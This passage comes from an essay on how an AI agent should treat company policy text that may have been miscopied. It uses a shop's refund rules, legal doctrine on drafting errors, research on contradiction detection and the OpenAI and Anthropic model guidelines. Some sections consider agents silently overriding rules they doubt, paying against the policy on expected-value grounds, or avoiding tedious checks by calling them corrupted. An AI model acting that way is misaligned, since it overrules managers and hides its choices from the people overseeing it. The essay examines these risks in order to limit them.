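Plausible errors can do less immediate damage than obvious ones, but they can also go unnoticed for longer. If the scanner turns a $500 approval limit into $800, only refunds between those two amounts escape approval, whereas a limit of $5,000,000 would in effect remove the approval rule. But someone would probably query the $5,000,000 limit on the first day, while the $800 limit could stay in use until a manager next compared it with the original.

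## Telling a corrupted rule from an unusual one

A rule can look wrong because of a copying error or because somebody wrote it that way. A US law once required holders of mining claims to file certain papers every year "prior to December 31". The Supreme Court held that anything filed after 30 December was late, although people had understandably thought they could file on 31 December. A dissent in the Ninth Circuit's *Amalgamated Transit Union Local 1309 v. Laidlaw Transit Services, Inc.* (2006), a federal appeals case about another strange deadline, cites this ruling as a reminder that an irrational-looking deadline can still be the law. Companies write strange rules too. The original wording of the airline policy that Choi and colleagues tested looks garbled, because it compensates customers for a delay only if they also want to change or cancel the booking.

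An agent that treated every strange rule as corrupted would refuse to follow many genuine ones. It needs to look for signs that are more common in miscopied rules than in unusual but genuine ones.

### Traces in the six corrupted refund rules

A corrupted rule may contradict another clause. The numbering may jump from 4 to 6, or a sentence may refer to a section that isn't there. A number can be far too large or too small for its unit, as when a lost zero turns a 30-day refund period into 3 days. A rule can also defeat its own purpose, conflict with what the agent's tools permit, or have an old date. The table applies these signs to the six corruptions of the shop's policy.

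| Corruption | Sign in the refund sentences themselves | Sign the agent might find elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| "not" lost | A ban on asking managers about large refunds defeats the purpose of having a threshold | The payment tool rejects refunds over $500 without an approval code |
| $500 read as $5,000 | None | The tool's limit is still $500, or the shop sells nothing over $2,000 |
| 30 read as 80 | None, though 80 days is an unusual period | The customer's receipt gives 30 days |
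| Older version retrieved | None | The page has an old date, or the receipt gives 30 days |
| Approval sentence missing | None | The numbering skips a clause, or the payment tool asks for an approver's name |
| Struck-out sentence restored | None | Another clause explains how to refund opened items |

Only the lost "not" leaves a clear sign in the sentences themselves. The signs in the last column exist only if the shop numbers its clauses or prints the refund period on receipts. Some processing can also remove them. If a model rewrites the policy as a new numbered list, it will number the surviving clauses 1, 2, 3, and the gap in the numbering will disappear.

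A disagreement between two sources also doesn't show which one is wrong. If the policy allows $5,000 but the payment tool stops at $500, a scanner may have added a zero to the policy, or the managers may have raised the limit and forgotten to update the tool.

Many wrong numbers are as plausible as the right ones. Doulcet and colleagues include a change from $4,200 to $4,700 among their test errors, and nobody could spot it without the original or a related figure. The misread refund period is nearly as hard to spot. A second shop could have the same policy, except that its managers really did choose 80 days. Its correct page would be identical to the first shop's corrupted page, so even a more capable model, if it had only the page, would have to judge both the same way and would be wrong about one of them.

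A reader can still estimate whether a rule is more likely to be corrupted or just unusual. Few shops allow 80 days for refunds, and scanners do confuse 3 with 8, so some suspicion is reasonable. The outdated 60-day rule is even harder to detect, since 60 days is a common refund period and every character is correct.

### Finding contradictions

Contradiction is the easiest of these signs to test, because researchers can plant it in real documents. For *Better Call CLAUSE*, Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025) used a language model to produce more than 7,500 altered versions of real contracts. The alterations include omissions, inconsistencies and vague wording. Some contradict the rest of the contract, and others contradict the law.

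A high detection rate is useful only if the rate of false alarms is low. In the simplest task, four models read altered and unaltered contracts and answered yes or no to whether each contained a discrepancy. On one of the two sets of contracts, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the researchers rank first, answered yes for 90% to 96% of the altered contracts, depending on the type of flaw. But only about half of its yes answers were right, and its accuracy figures imply that it also answered yes for about 95% of the unaltered contracts, so its answers were useless for telling the two apart. Some unaltered contracts may have had real flaws, and the models were small or older ones even in 2025.

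A newer study got much better results by comparing clauses in pairs. In *CLASH*, Abdullah As Sami, Youjian Tang and colleagues (2026) planted 150 contradictions in the staff policies of a local government and the University of South Florida. Some planted clauses reverse an obligation, while others change a number, a deadline or the person with the final say.

The local government's policies contain 1,755 clauses, which make about 1.5 million pairs. To narrow these down, a language model adds a sentence to each clause explaining what it covers, and writes an imaginary clause that would contradict it. A search then looks for clauses that resemble both the real clause and the imaginary one, which leaves about 31,000 pairs. A small model screens these and keeps 490. A stronger model then judges each remaining pair, reading up to five clauses on either side of each clause in the pair.

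With GPT-5.1 as the judge, the system found 76 of the 100 contradictions in the local government's policies, with five false alarms, and 43 of the 50 in the university's, with six. The false alarm counts leave out any that involved a planted clause or the clause it was written to contradict, so a real user would see more.

When GPT-5.1 judged the same pairs without the surrounding clauses, false alarms rose to 29 in each set. A general rule often seems to contradict another clause until the reader sees the exception printed next to it. An agent that retrieves short passages could make the same mistake even if the policy was copied perfectly. Models did even worse when asked to find every contradiction in a whole document. The two models tested this way found more than 90% of the planted contradictions within single documents, but less than 14% of what they reported was correct.

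Even the good results probably overstate how often such a system would catch a corrupted rule. The researchers wrote each planted clause to contradict an existing one, so the system could find every error by comparing clauses. But if a scanner changes the shop's refund period from 30 to 80 and the rules give that period only once, no other clause will conflict with the wrong number.

Uncorrupted rules can also contradict each other. The system found three contradictions in the university's own regulations and two in US Defense Department personnel policies, and people confirmed all five against the sources. One university regulation denies employees without permanent status the right to file a grievance over dismissal, while another lets them file one if the university misapplies a regulation. *Policy Central* reports a police department whose policy requires two hours of annual refresher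 training in one section and four in another. So an agent that finds two refund periods in a policy may be reading an accurate copy of an inconsistent policy.

Real conflicts can be hard to find, too. Policy Central's more thorough method recognised 23 of 26 conflicts when it received the two sections together, but only 16 when it had to find the sections. For example, one rule bars narcotics officers from ever wearing uniform off duty, while another requires officers to wear it on extra-duty jobs. The rules share so little wording that a similarity search ranked neither among the other's 20 nearest matches.

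### How much one sign should count

The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose that 1% of the clauses an agent reads are corrupted, and that a clause looks odd 20% of the time when corrupted and 2% of the time when genuine. Among 10,000 clauses, 100 are corrupted, and 20 of those look odd. Of the 9,900 genuine clauses, 198 look odd. The probability that an odd clause is corrupted is therefore

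20 ÷ (20 + 198) ≈ 9%

If 1% of clauses are corrupted, and corrupted clauses are ten times as likely as genuine ones to look odd, about ten in eleven odd clauses are still genuine, because genuine clauses are so much more common. If 80% of corrupted clauses look normal, finding nothing odd lowers the probability of corruption only from 1% to about 0.8%.

Now suppose the agent finds a second sign. Its payment tool rejects something the clause permits, and such a mismatch is 20 times as likely with a corrupted clause as with a genuine one. If the two signs are independent, the second multiplies the odds by 20:

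20 : 198 becomes 400 : 198, or about 67%

Independence here means that odd-looking clauses are no more likely than others to have a mismatch, both among corrupted clauses and among genuine ones. Many pairs of signs fail this test. For example, the second sign might be that another language model also flags the clause as odd. Models learn from similar text, so they tend to flag the same rules, including genuine ones. If the second model always agreed with the first, its flag would add no information and the probability would stay at 9%. If it flagged 60% of the odd corrupted clauses and 20% of the odd genuine ones, the odds would only triple, raising the probability to about 23%.

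The lost "not" in the refund policy shows how easily one sign of corruption can be counted as two. The sentence looks odd because it defeats the purpose of an approval limit, so its oddness isn't separate evidence. The payment tool is better evidence if a developer set its limit from the original policy. If the developer used the same faulty copy, the tool and the text will match, but the match won't show that the text is correct.

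The probability that a clause is corrupted also depends heavily on how common corruption is. If only 0.1% of clauses are corrupted, the same two independent signs give a probability of about 17%.

### How courts correct a mistaken text

Judges face a similar problem when a law seems to contain a slip. Under the *scrivener's error* doctrine, named after the clerks who copied documents by hand, a US court can correct an obvious clerical mistake in a statute. One example, from the dissent in *Amalgamated Transit Union*, is a law that required somebody to supply a certificate "upon request" of a request, where it should have read "upon receipt".

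British courts can also correct drafting mistakes, and the House of Lords' *Inco Europe Ltd and Others v. First Choice Distribution* (2000) explains when they may do so. A minor amendment to the law on appeals, read literally, abolished a right of appeal that nobody had proposed to abolish. The judges held that a court may add, remove or replace words only if it is "abundantly sure" of three things: the purpose of the provision, that the drafter and Parliament failed by oversight to achieve it, and the substance of what Parliament would have enacted otherwise. Lord Nicholls called the last condition crucial because a court that guessed at the missing rule would be making law. Even when a court is sure of all three, it may refuse to make the correction if the change is too large or the law is a criminal one. The test for contracts is similar. According to the Lloyd's Law Reporter's *Chartbrook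 v Persimmon* (2009), both the mistake and the correction must be clear from the document itself.

Many corrupted policies would fail the last condition. If the clause numbers jump from 4 to 6, a reader can be fairly sure that a clause is missing but can't tell what it required. Even a reader who knows that a $5,000 limit is wrong can't tell whether the original was $500 or $1,000.

Guesses also tend to favour ordinary rules. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) describes a test in which six models picked the hidden clause in each of 119 commercial contracts from four options. They were right 87% of the time overall and 93.6% of the time when the clause matched the usual default, so they did worse on unusual clauses. An agent with a damaged policy has a harder task, because it has no short list of options that includes the right one.

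The U.S. Supreme Court corrected the punctuation of a 1916 act of Congress in *United States National Bank of Oregon v. Independent Insurance Agents of America* (1993). The act allowed national banks in places with up to 5,000 people to sell insurance. From 1952, the United States Code, a compilation of federal laws, omitted this rule, with a note that Congress had repealed it in 1918. Whether Congress had repealed it depended on the placement of quotation marks in the 1916 act. As printed, they put the insurance rule inside a section that Congress restated in 1918 without the rule.

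The court unanimously decided that the punctuation marks were in the wrong place. The act's structure, its title, the subject matter of the neighbouring paragraphs and the words "this Act" in the preceding paragraph all indicated that the rule belonged to section 13 of a different law, the Federal Reserve Act, a section that the 1918 restatement did not touch. The judges added that they would not have overridden the punctuation because of the title alone. Their case was strong because a single misplaced mark could not explain all the other evidence.

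The Code was a corrupted copy of the Statutes at Large, the official and authoritative record of what Congress enacted. It omitted a rule that was still in force. A reader of the Code could have found a sign of the error, because Congress amended the supposedly repealed rule in 1982.

Courts disagreed about a 2005 law that let people appeal certain orders in class actions if they applied "not less than 7 days" after the order. Read literally, this imposes a week's wait and sets no final deadline. Time limits for appeals normally set a deadline and require no wait, so "less" looked like a mistake for "more". The Ninth Circuit read it as "more" but did not apply that reading to the workers in the case, who had filed after 43 days. The Seventh Circuit refused to make the change in *Spivey v. Vertrue, Inc.* (2008). It accepted a petition that had arrived on the tenth day, reasoning that people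 should be safe in relying on a law's actual words.

Six Ninth Circuit judges had already objected that changing the word amounted to rewriting the law. They conceded that the deadline might be "dumb" but said it was grammatical and workable, and that a court could not rule out that someone had intended it. Four other federal laws set a minimum wait with no final deadline. The panel had also relied on a Senate report dated ten days after the President signed the bill, so no member of Congress could have read it before voting. The dissenters worried that if judges could reverse a clear word, nobody could safely rely on a published law. The panel replied that courts should carry out what Congress intended, and that the dissenters would never let evidence of intent outweigh the literal text. In 2009 Congress changed the wording to "not more than 10 days", which supports the judges who had seen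 a mistake.

The objection about rewriting has less force against restoring a corrupted copy. Congress had enacted the word "less", whereas the shop's managers never approved a period of 80 days, so going back to 30 would respect their decision. But an agent that has only the copy cannot be sure that 80 is an error, and "correcting" it might overrule managers who chose 80 days on purpose. The judges in the class-action cases had no text more authoritative than the statute to consult, but the shop's original policy may still be on file.

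## What an agent should do when it suspects an error

If the shop's agent can open the original policy, it should first compare its copy with the original. Often it can't, because it has access only to the search index, or because the original is a signed page in a filing cabinet. It then has to handle a customer's request under a rule it doubts.

The copy that has lost the word "not" reads, "Refunds over $500 must be issued without a manager's approval." A customer is waiting for a $900 refund. The rule looks odd, but another shop might have written it on purpose, perhaps because its managers used to leave large refunds unapproved for weeks.

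### Six responses to the same sentence

| Response | If a scanner dropped the "not" | If the managers wrote it that way |
|---|---|---|
| Obey | Pays $900 that a manager might have refused | Acts correctly |
| Obey and flag | Pays the $900, but someone may fix the policy before the next request | Acts correctly and sends a needless message |
| Silent repair | Gets approval, but leaves the error in the file | Breaks the rule, and nobody learns why |
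| Take only steps allowed under both readings | Checks the order and prepares the payment, but doesn't send it | Does the same, so the customer waits |
| Ask and wait | Learns of the error and gets approval | Pays after a delay |
| Refuse | Turns away a customer whose refund a manager might have approved | Turns away a customer entitled to $900 |

An agent has good reasons to obey a rule that it suspects is wrong. Most odd rules are genuine, about ten in eleven on the illustrative figures given earlier, and a company needs agents that follow its rules even when they seem strange. The agent also knows very little about the shop, and doesn't know whether the managers have discussed late refunds. But if the rule is corrupted, an obedient agent will make the same mistake with every customer until somebody notices the payments.

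Adding a flag takes little effort and gives someone the chance to correct the file. This is enough when a mistake does little harm or is easy to undo, such as a wrong note on an account, but it doesn't recover $900 that has already gone out.

An agent that silently corrects a suspected error in its rules leaves the error in the file. Its guess will often be right, and most readers could say where the "not" belongs. But if the guess is wrong, the agent has overruled the managers, and they have no easy way to find out. When a court corrects a slip in a statute, by contrast, it publishes its reasons.

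The type of corruption determines how far an agent can get by taking only steps that both readings allow. If a scanner turned $500 into $5,000, the agent can get approval for the $900 refund and finish the job without knowing which limit is right, because approval satisfies both. With the lost "not", one reading requires approval and the other forbids it, so no way of paying satisfies both. The agent can check the delivery date and prepare the payment, but then it needs someone to tell it which reading is right.

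Asking can help if the agent asks the right person. The customer is already in the conversation but stands to gain $900 and has probably never seen the signed policy. A manager can check the policy, though this takes some working time and delays the customer. The agent can ask whether the sentence is correct without breaking even the odd version of the rule, because that is different from seeking approval for the refund.

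Refusing a refund keeps money in the shop, but it may deny the customer a refund they are entitled to under either reading. If the agent refuses without saying why, the error also stays in the file. Refusal makes more sense when the action could do serious harm and nobody is available to answer.

### What OpenAI asks of its models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave. It ranks instructions by their source, with OpenAI's own rules first, then the developer's instructions, then the user's. A model should usually ignore an instruction if it conflicts with a higher-ranking one, if a later message at the same level replaces it, or if the model suspects it "to be mistaken".

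Taken alone, this would be poor advice for the shop. An agent that ignores the sentence about large refunds is left with the 30-day rule, which would let it pay the $900. But another passage tells models to take special care when an instruction seems to go against what the user wants, when the user may have made a mistake, and when the origin of an instruction is unclear. OpenAI's example of a mistake is a user who forgets a "not", and its example of unclear origin is a web page that an attacker has corrupted since the user last checked it. In these situations, the model should lean towards asking before "any potentially costly actions". The agent could therefore look up the order freely but should ask before paying.

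Neither example is quite a copying error in a company's policy, since one is a slip by the person giving the instruction and the other is an attack. In a longer example that comes closer, a user tells the model to follow the security updates on a company wiki, where someone has added orders to switch off two-factor authentication and give outside accounts administrative access. The model should ask the user to confirm before changing anything. It has a good chance of noticing the problem because those orders contradict ordinary security practice, whereas a $5,000 refund limit doesn't contradict anything the model would know.

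The way the policy reaches the agent also affects its standing. If the developer pastes it into the agent's instructions, it has the developer's authority. If the agent fetches it with a search tool, it has none by default, because OpenAI treats tool results and attached files as information. The developer can change this by telling the agent to follow the policy it finds. The model then has four ways to treat an instruction in a tool result:

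- Ignore it if it clearly has nothing to do with the task.
- Follow it if it is clearly intended and low risk.
- Ask if it might be intended but could have serious side effects.
- Otherwise act on a best guess and "loudly call out the assumption".

The last of these allows a repair with a flag, and none of them allows a silent one.

These passages come from the version of 27 October 2025, and OpenAI published a revision on 18 August 2026. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list changes to the guidance on teenagers, false premises, older models, and capabilities and limits. They list none to the treatment of mistaken instructions, so the wording is probably unchanged. However, they also mention "a few other small changes and copy edits", which could affect these passages.

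The Model Spec is a target that models don't always meet. OpenAI reports an overall compliance rate of 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking, up from 72% for GPT-4o. These rates cover everything from tone to safety, so the rate for cases where a model suspects a mistake could be quite different.

### What Anthropic asks of Claude

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the behaviour that Anthropic wants from its Claude models. Its default for unusual instructions is closer to obedience. Claude should generally follow an unusual instruction from an *operator*, a company that builds a product on Claude, "as long as there is plausibly a legitimate business reason" for it, even if the operator doesn't state the reason.

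Their example is an airline that tells its customer service agent not to discuss the weather, even if a customer asks. The instruction may seem unhelpful, but the airline probably doesn't want passengers to take a remark about the weather as official advice on delays. A new employee would assume the airline had a reason like this and comply.

This guidance protects unusual but genuine rules, but it can also protect corrupted ones, because people can think of a business reason for almost any rule. For example, it was easy to invent the second shop's reason for keeping managers out of large refunds.

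Askell and colleagues limit this trust in two ways. Operators get less benefit of the doubt the more harm their instructions could do, and Claude should be more careful with instructions that unlock behaviors than with those that restrict them. For example, when a user's message contains text that claims to come from the operator, Claude can comply if the text says not to swear, but should be wary if it lifts a restriction. By the same reasoning, an agent should be more suspicious of a sentence that removes a required approval than of one that adds a limit. This suits a shop worried about losing money, but it would make an agent less likely to question the restored ban on refunds for opened items.

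The constitution says Claude should ask for clarification "in cases of genuine ambiguity", but it also lists asking more questions than necessary on simple tasks as a fault. In one of its examples, an operator requires answers in formal English, and a user writes in French. The operator may have cared about formality and not considered other languages, or may have wanted English whatever the user speaks. If the context doesn't settle it, Claude might answer formally in both English and French instead of asking, since that roughly fits both readings.

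Claude should preferably raise concerns before it starts a task, like a surgeon who declines an operation instead of stopping halfway. If departing from the operator's wishes seems justified, Claude should choose the most cautious option, such as raising a concern or declining to continue. The shop's agent should ideally question the odd sentence when it first reads the policy, before it has told anyone that $900 is on the way.

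The two companies' guidance mostly agrees that a model should check before taking consequential actions that are hard to reverse. It differs more on rules that are odd but harmless. A model following Anthropic's guidance would assume that the airline had a reason for its weather rule, while OpenAI's clause on mistaken instructions gives a model some room to set such a rule aside. However, OpenAI also encourages models to get on with the job. It tells them to avoid trivial questions, and its *Our approach to the Model Spec* says agents should fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling the effects of their actions.

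### When a question is worth its cost

Neither document gives a formula for when to ask, but decision theory offers a simple one. Let *p* be the probability that the rule is corrupted, *L* the loss if the agent acts on a corrupted rule, and *c* the cost of asking. The agent should ask when

*p* × *L* > *c*

Suppose that *p* is 9%, the earlier estimate for a clause with one odd feature, and that a question takes $10 of a manager's time. If a mistake would cost $5,000, the expected loss is $450, so the agent should ask. If it would cost $50, the expected loss is $4.50, so the agent should proceed without asking. The break-even point is a mistake that would cost about $111.

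The loss on the camera is less than the full $900, because a manager might well have approved the refund. If managers refuse one such request in five, skipping the approval costs $180 on average. Nine percent of that is $16.20, so the question is still barely worth asking.

The rule is a special case of the *value of information*, which is how much better a decision is likely to turn out once the answer is known:

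value of asking = expected result with the answer − expected result of acting now

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, built an agent that estimates the value of asking a user each possible question, and asks only if that value outweighs the burden on the user. They tested it on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping. The agent matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. One alternative was to ask whenever the model's confidence fell below a fixed level. This method ignores what a mistake would cost, so it treats a $50 risk like a $5,000 one, and the researchers had to retune it for each task.

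Their agent asked about things a shopper knows, such as their own preferences. Questions about a damaged policy are harder to answer, and the simple rule depends on several assumptions that may be wrong.

Asking a question helps only if someone can answer in time. Askell and colleagues tell Claude to assume that the operator is not taking part in the conversation unless the context suggests otherwise. Even a manager who replies at once may have opened the same corrupted file, and will then confirm the wrong rule. If there is only a 50% chance of a useful answer, asking is worth half as much as when a useful answer is certain.

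It also assumes that the agent knows the probability of corruption. Estimates are *calibrated* if they match how often things happen, so that about 9% of the rules an agent rates as 9% likely to be corrupted are corrupted. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) reports that calibrated starting estimates are key to good decisions when agents have to weigh costs. If the true probability is 0.1%, a $5,000 mistake has an expected cost of only $5, so the $10 question isn't worth asking.

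A third assumption is that the loss is limited to one request. The same sentence will also apply to later customers, and one answer can settle it for all of them. If 100 customers each make a request that puts $50 at risk, the expected loss is $450, so a single $10 question is easily worth asking. An agent that weighs each request separately would compare the $10 with an expected loss of only $4.50 and never ask.

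Finally, an agent should ask about a suspected error only if the answer could change what it does. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) tests agents on this, and describes a good agent as one that finds the few missing facts that affect its decision instead of asking about everything. If a customer wants an $80 refund, the agent can pay it immediately whether the approval limit is $500 or $5,000, and report its doubt about the limit separately.

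Some questions are also more disruptive than others. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites earlier research showing that the timing of an interruption affects how well people work, and that they need time to recover from badly timed ones. A question sent before the shop opens may be much less disruptive than one sent during the lunchtime rush.

### More caution but no new permissions

When asking costs too much, the method of Dong and colleagues has the agent take whichever action looks best on its current beliefs, which can mean breaking a rule it doubts. Suppose the policy reads "Opened items cannot be refunded", and the agent has good evidence that this is a deleted sentence, with a probability of 67%. Wrongly refusing a refund costs the shop $50 in goodwill, wrongly paying one costs $20, and asking costs $10. The expected loss is $33.50 for refusing and $6.60 for paying, so the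 cheapest choice is to pay without asking, even though the only policy the agent has forbids it.

One proposal for preventing this is that suspicion may make an agent more cautious but never give it new permissions. Let *C* be the operative copy, as before, and let *G* be the agent's best guess at the authoritative text. Until someone answers, the agent may take action *a* in situation *s* only if

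*C*(*s*, *a*) = allow and *G*(*s*, *a*) = allow

The table applies this to the shop's corrupted rules, assuming that the agent suspects the right error.

| Suspected error | Request | What the agent may do before anyone answers |
|---|---|---|
| "not" lost | $900 | Prepare the payment but not send it |
| $500 read as $5,000 | $900 | Pay once a manager approves |
| 30 read as 80, or an old 60-day rule | $80, on day 45 | Hold the request |
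| Approval sentence missing | $900 | Unclear, because the agent may have no guess to compare |
| Struck-out sentence restored | $80, opened box | Hold the refund |

The proposal works well for rules that have become too lenient, which make up most of the table. If the agent sees only a jump in the clause numbers, it can't apply the test, so the shop would need a default, such as holding every payment above a certain amount. The proposal works less well for the restored sentence, because a customer who is entitled to a refund has to wait for it even though the agent is fairly sure that the rule is wrong.

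In exchange, a mistaken suspicion usually causes only a delay. The proposal also makes the agent harder to manipulate. If a customer wrote, "Your $500 limit is a scanning error, it should be $5,000", the agent would still have to get approval, even if it found this convincing. The agent's own reasoning can mislead it too. Askell and colleagues warn that a series of plausible steps can lead Claude to a harmful conclusion, and an agent trying to finish a task may find it easy to see errors in whatever rule is in the way. OpenAI similarly requires a model to stay within its agreed limits even if going beyond them seems to be in the user's interest.

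The proposal looks worst when a corrupted rule forbids something urgent. Suppose the shop's policy says, "Do not wait for approval before telling a customer to unplug a recalled charger", and the agent's copy has lost the "not". At two in the morning, a customer writes that their recalled charger is smoking. The agent strongly suspects an error in its copy, which forbids an immediate warning, but all the managers are asleep. Under the proposal as stated, the agent would have to say nothing until one of them woke up.

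No sensible company would want that, and Anthropic's guidance already prevents it. When someone's life is at risk, Claude should by default refer users to emergency services or give basic safety information, whatever the operator's instructions. Claude could therefore tell the customer to unplug the charger, if that is safe, and call the fire service. It would not need to decide whether the rule was corrupted, because it should give the warning even if the managers had really written the rule. Suspecting an error still gives the agent no extra permission, because its permission to give the warning comes from a separate rule that somebody approved in advance.

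The decision is harder when only money is at stake. Suppose the policy says, "Agents must now hold suspicious orders for review", and a parsing error changes "now" to "not". A $40,000 camera order, apparently placed with a stolen card, will leave the warehouse at six in the morning. No life is in danger, so the emergency rule doesn't apply, and an agent that can't reach anyone has to let the order ship.

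The shop could reduce this risk by giving the agent a limited emergency power, such as delaying any shipment for two hours. It should choose steps that are easy to reverse and store the permission outside the policy file, so that one parsing error can't damage both. The shop won't foresee every emergency, and this approach will sometimes cost it money, but it still seems better than letting agents override any rule they doubt, since most of those rules would be genuine. Anthropic accepts a similar tradeoff for the few things Claude must never do. Those prohibitions hold even where breaking one would prevent something worse, because Anthropic values predictable behaviour more than the benefit of making exceptions.

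### What a useful flag contains

All of this depends on someone reading the agent's message and being able to act on it. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) notes that without specific training signals, language models tend to ask safe, generic questions that produce little information. For example, if an agent asks "Is the refund policy correct?", a busy manager will probably glance at the page and say yes.

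A flag about the camera refund could read:

> A $900 refund is on hold. My copy of the policy reads, "Refunds over $500 must be issued without a manager's approval" (refunds.pdf, page 3, indexed 12 August). The payment tool rejects refunds over $500 without an approval code, so the copy may have lost the word "not", though this is a guess. Could you check the signed policy itself to see whether these refunds require a manager's approval? The search system may show you the same text I have. The customer expects an answer by 5 p.m. tomorrow.

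The exact quotation and its location let the manager find the passage and compare it with the original, and the reason lets the manager judge whether the doubt is serious. The agent labels its guess as a guess so nobody copies it into the policy as fact. The question has a yes or no answer, and each answer leads to a different action. The message also gives the amount, what the agent has done so far and when it needs a reply.

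Managers may ignore even a well-written flag, particularly if most flags turn out to be false alarms. OpenAI similarly warns that people asked to confirm too many trivial actions may start confirming everything automatically. The agent can help by sending one flag for each doubtful clause instead of one for each customer. If forty customers ask for large refunds, the manager should get one message listing all forty requests. Low-stakes flags can wait for a weekly summary, while urgent ones go to a named person responsible for the policy.

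The shop also has to decide what happens if nobody replies to the agent's flag. If the agent pays after a day of silence, an ignored flag has the same result as no flag. If it keeps holding the payment, the customer will eventually complain and someone will have to look at the rule. Holding is better for large payments, although it makes customers wait because managers neglected the flag. For small payments, the agent can pay and leave the flag open.

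Once a manager answers, somebody should correct the file and rebuild the index. If the answer exists only in one agent's history, it may be lost at the next compaction, and other agents will never see it. They would then ask the same question again, and managers who keep getting repeat questions are likely to start ignoring the agents.

The opposite worry is that agents will use suspicion as an excuse to disobey. The limit on new permissions prevents much of this, since an agent can't gain access or spend money by doubting a rule. But it could still avoid work by claiming that a tedious checking procedure looked corrupted and leaving the checks undone while it waited for an answer.

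This is easier to detect when an agent flags suspected errors than when it silently disobeys, because someone can compare each flagged passage with the original. The shop can count how many of the flags were right and check whether the wrong ones mostly concerned rules that made the agent's job harder. That pattern wouldn't prove bad faith, since an honest agent may also examine a rule closely only when the rule gets in its way. But it would give the shop a reason to test whether the agent still finds fault with correct copies of those rules.

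## Checks on the copy outside the agent

An agent that has only its own copy will rarely notice that a $5,000 refund limit or a 60-day refund period is wrong, but comparing the copy with the signed policy reveals both errors. Software can do much of this comparison, though each method detects only some kinds of error.

### File hashes

A *cryptographic hash* is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into 64 characters. The same file always gives the same result, and changing a single letter gives a completely different one. The shop can record the hash when its managers approve the policy and recompute it each time an agent opens the file. If the two hashes match, the file hasn't changed.

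Comparing the policy's current hash with one stored outside the agent would catch an agent that had reorganised the policy and saved a damaged version over the original. But if the scanner had turned $500 into $5,000 before the shop hashed the text, the hash would match every time. Hashing the scan shows that the parser received the right file, but not that it read the file correctly. An outdated policy also keeps a valid hash, because nobody has altered it. Hashes can't be used to check a summary, because harmless rewording changes the hash just as losing a rule does.

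Hashes are more useful alongside a record of approvals. *ContextNest* (Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues, 2026) describes a document store that hashes each version together with its author, time and version number. The hashes reveal tampering but do not prevent it. Agents can read only published versions, and a log records which version each agent read. If the shop discovers that it has been overpaying customers, it could use such a log to find which refunds relied on the faulty text.

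### Two extractions of the same page

Two parsers can convert the same page, and a program can list every place where their outputs differ. If one outputs $500 and the other $5,000, a person checks the page for the correct amount.

Comparing two models' transcriptions of a page to find errors assumes that correct readings match and wrong ones differ. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Consensus Entropy* on 1,000 real PDF pages that people had scored for accuracy. Comparing transcriptions sorted pages by quality better than asking the second model to judge the first model's transcription. With a small second model, the F1 scores were 51.3 for comparing and 36.1 for judging. Comparing still left many bad pages undetected.

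A difference between two readings also doesn't show which one is right. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) compares two OCR programs on 400,000 scanned pages. Textract returned no text for 54% of the images of file folders, and Tesseract returned none for 23%. Tesseract's extra text could be words that Textract missed or stray marks that Tesseract misread as writing.

Agreement on a wrong answer is a harder problem, because the comparison raises no alarm. Gun (2026), in *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors*, explains it with simple arithmetic. Each reading of a number consists of three parts:

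reading A = correct value + shared error + A's own error

reading B = correct value + shared error + B's own error

Subtracting one from the other leaves only the difference between the two programs' own errors. The shared error cancels out, however large it is.

Gun had four models read the same passages from 15,600 US annual reports and record whether each report stated a numerical limit in a loan agreement, such as a maximum debt ratio. Two stronger models then read a sample of the reports in full. About one in twenty of the reports that all four models had marked as having no limit did contain one. All 16 misses in the sample came from steps that the four models had in common:

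- In eight, the prompt had not asked for that kind of clause.
- In five, the software that selected passages had left the clause out.
- In two, the limit was a formula, which a later step did not count as a number.
- In one, all four models found the limit, but a checking program discarded it because the sentence ran over a page break.

The shop would have the same problem with its deleted sentence on opened items, because two parsers that ignore strikethrough will both keep the sentence, and their outputs will match. The outputs will also match on 60 days if both parsers receive last year's file.

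Buying the second program from another company may not help much. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) measures how often two models accept the same false claim. One method gave 9.8% for pairs from the same family and 8.9% for pairs from different families, and another gave 8.4% and 8.9%. Giving the second program a different kind of input is more promising. For example, comparing a PDF's text layer with OCR of the page image would have exposed the faulty text layer in the Canadian inquiry report.

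Comparing two parsers' readings is still worthwhile when their errors overlap only partly. Suppose each parser misreads 2% of limits. If their errors were independent, both would misread the same limit in 0.04% of cases. In a separate test of twelve models, Gun found that pairs of models both departed from a reference answer about 5.5 times as often as they would if they did so independently. At that ratio, both parsers would misread 0.22% of limits, still far below the 2% that each misreads alone.

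### Human review of numbers, negations and exceptions

Few people would carefully compare a 100-page handbook with its original after every update. They would have much less to check if they looked only at the words and figures most likely to change a decision: amounts, dates, "not", "unless", "except" and "without". The shop's two sentences contain four of these ($500, "not", "without" and 30).

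The reviewer should start from an image of the original page and look for each item in the copy. Starting from the copy would miss a lost "not" or a lost sentence, because the missing text isn't there to look up. A second pass, from the copy to the original, finds additions, such as a rule that is crossed out on the original page. Neither pass shows whether the original is out of date.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a service that supports part of this work. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* describes how the service turns a policy document into formal rules. The service also splits the document into numbered statements and shows which rules each statement supports, so that an expert with no training in logic can look for statements that have no rule. But if the parsed file has already lost the approval sentence, both the statements and the rules will lack it, so the reviewer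 still needs the page image.

People miss errors too, as the doctors who reviewed AI-drafted messages did. A short checklist should help people catch more of them, but there is little direct evidence of how much it helps.

### Rules published as structured text

A company can avoid scanning errors by not scanning its rules. Its managers can approve a record with named fields and give software that record directly:

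| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Rule | Latest time for a refund request |
| Limit | 30 |
| Unit | Days after delivery |
| Version | 4 |
| In force from | 1 June 2026 |
| In force until | No end date |

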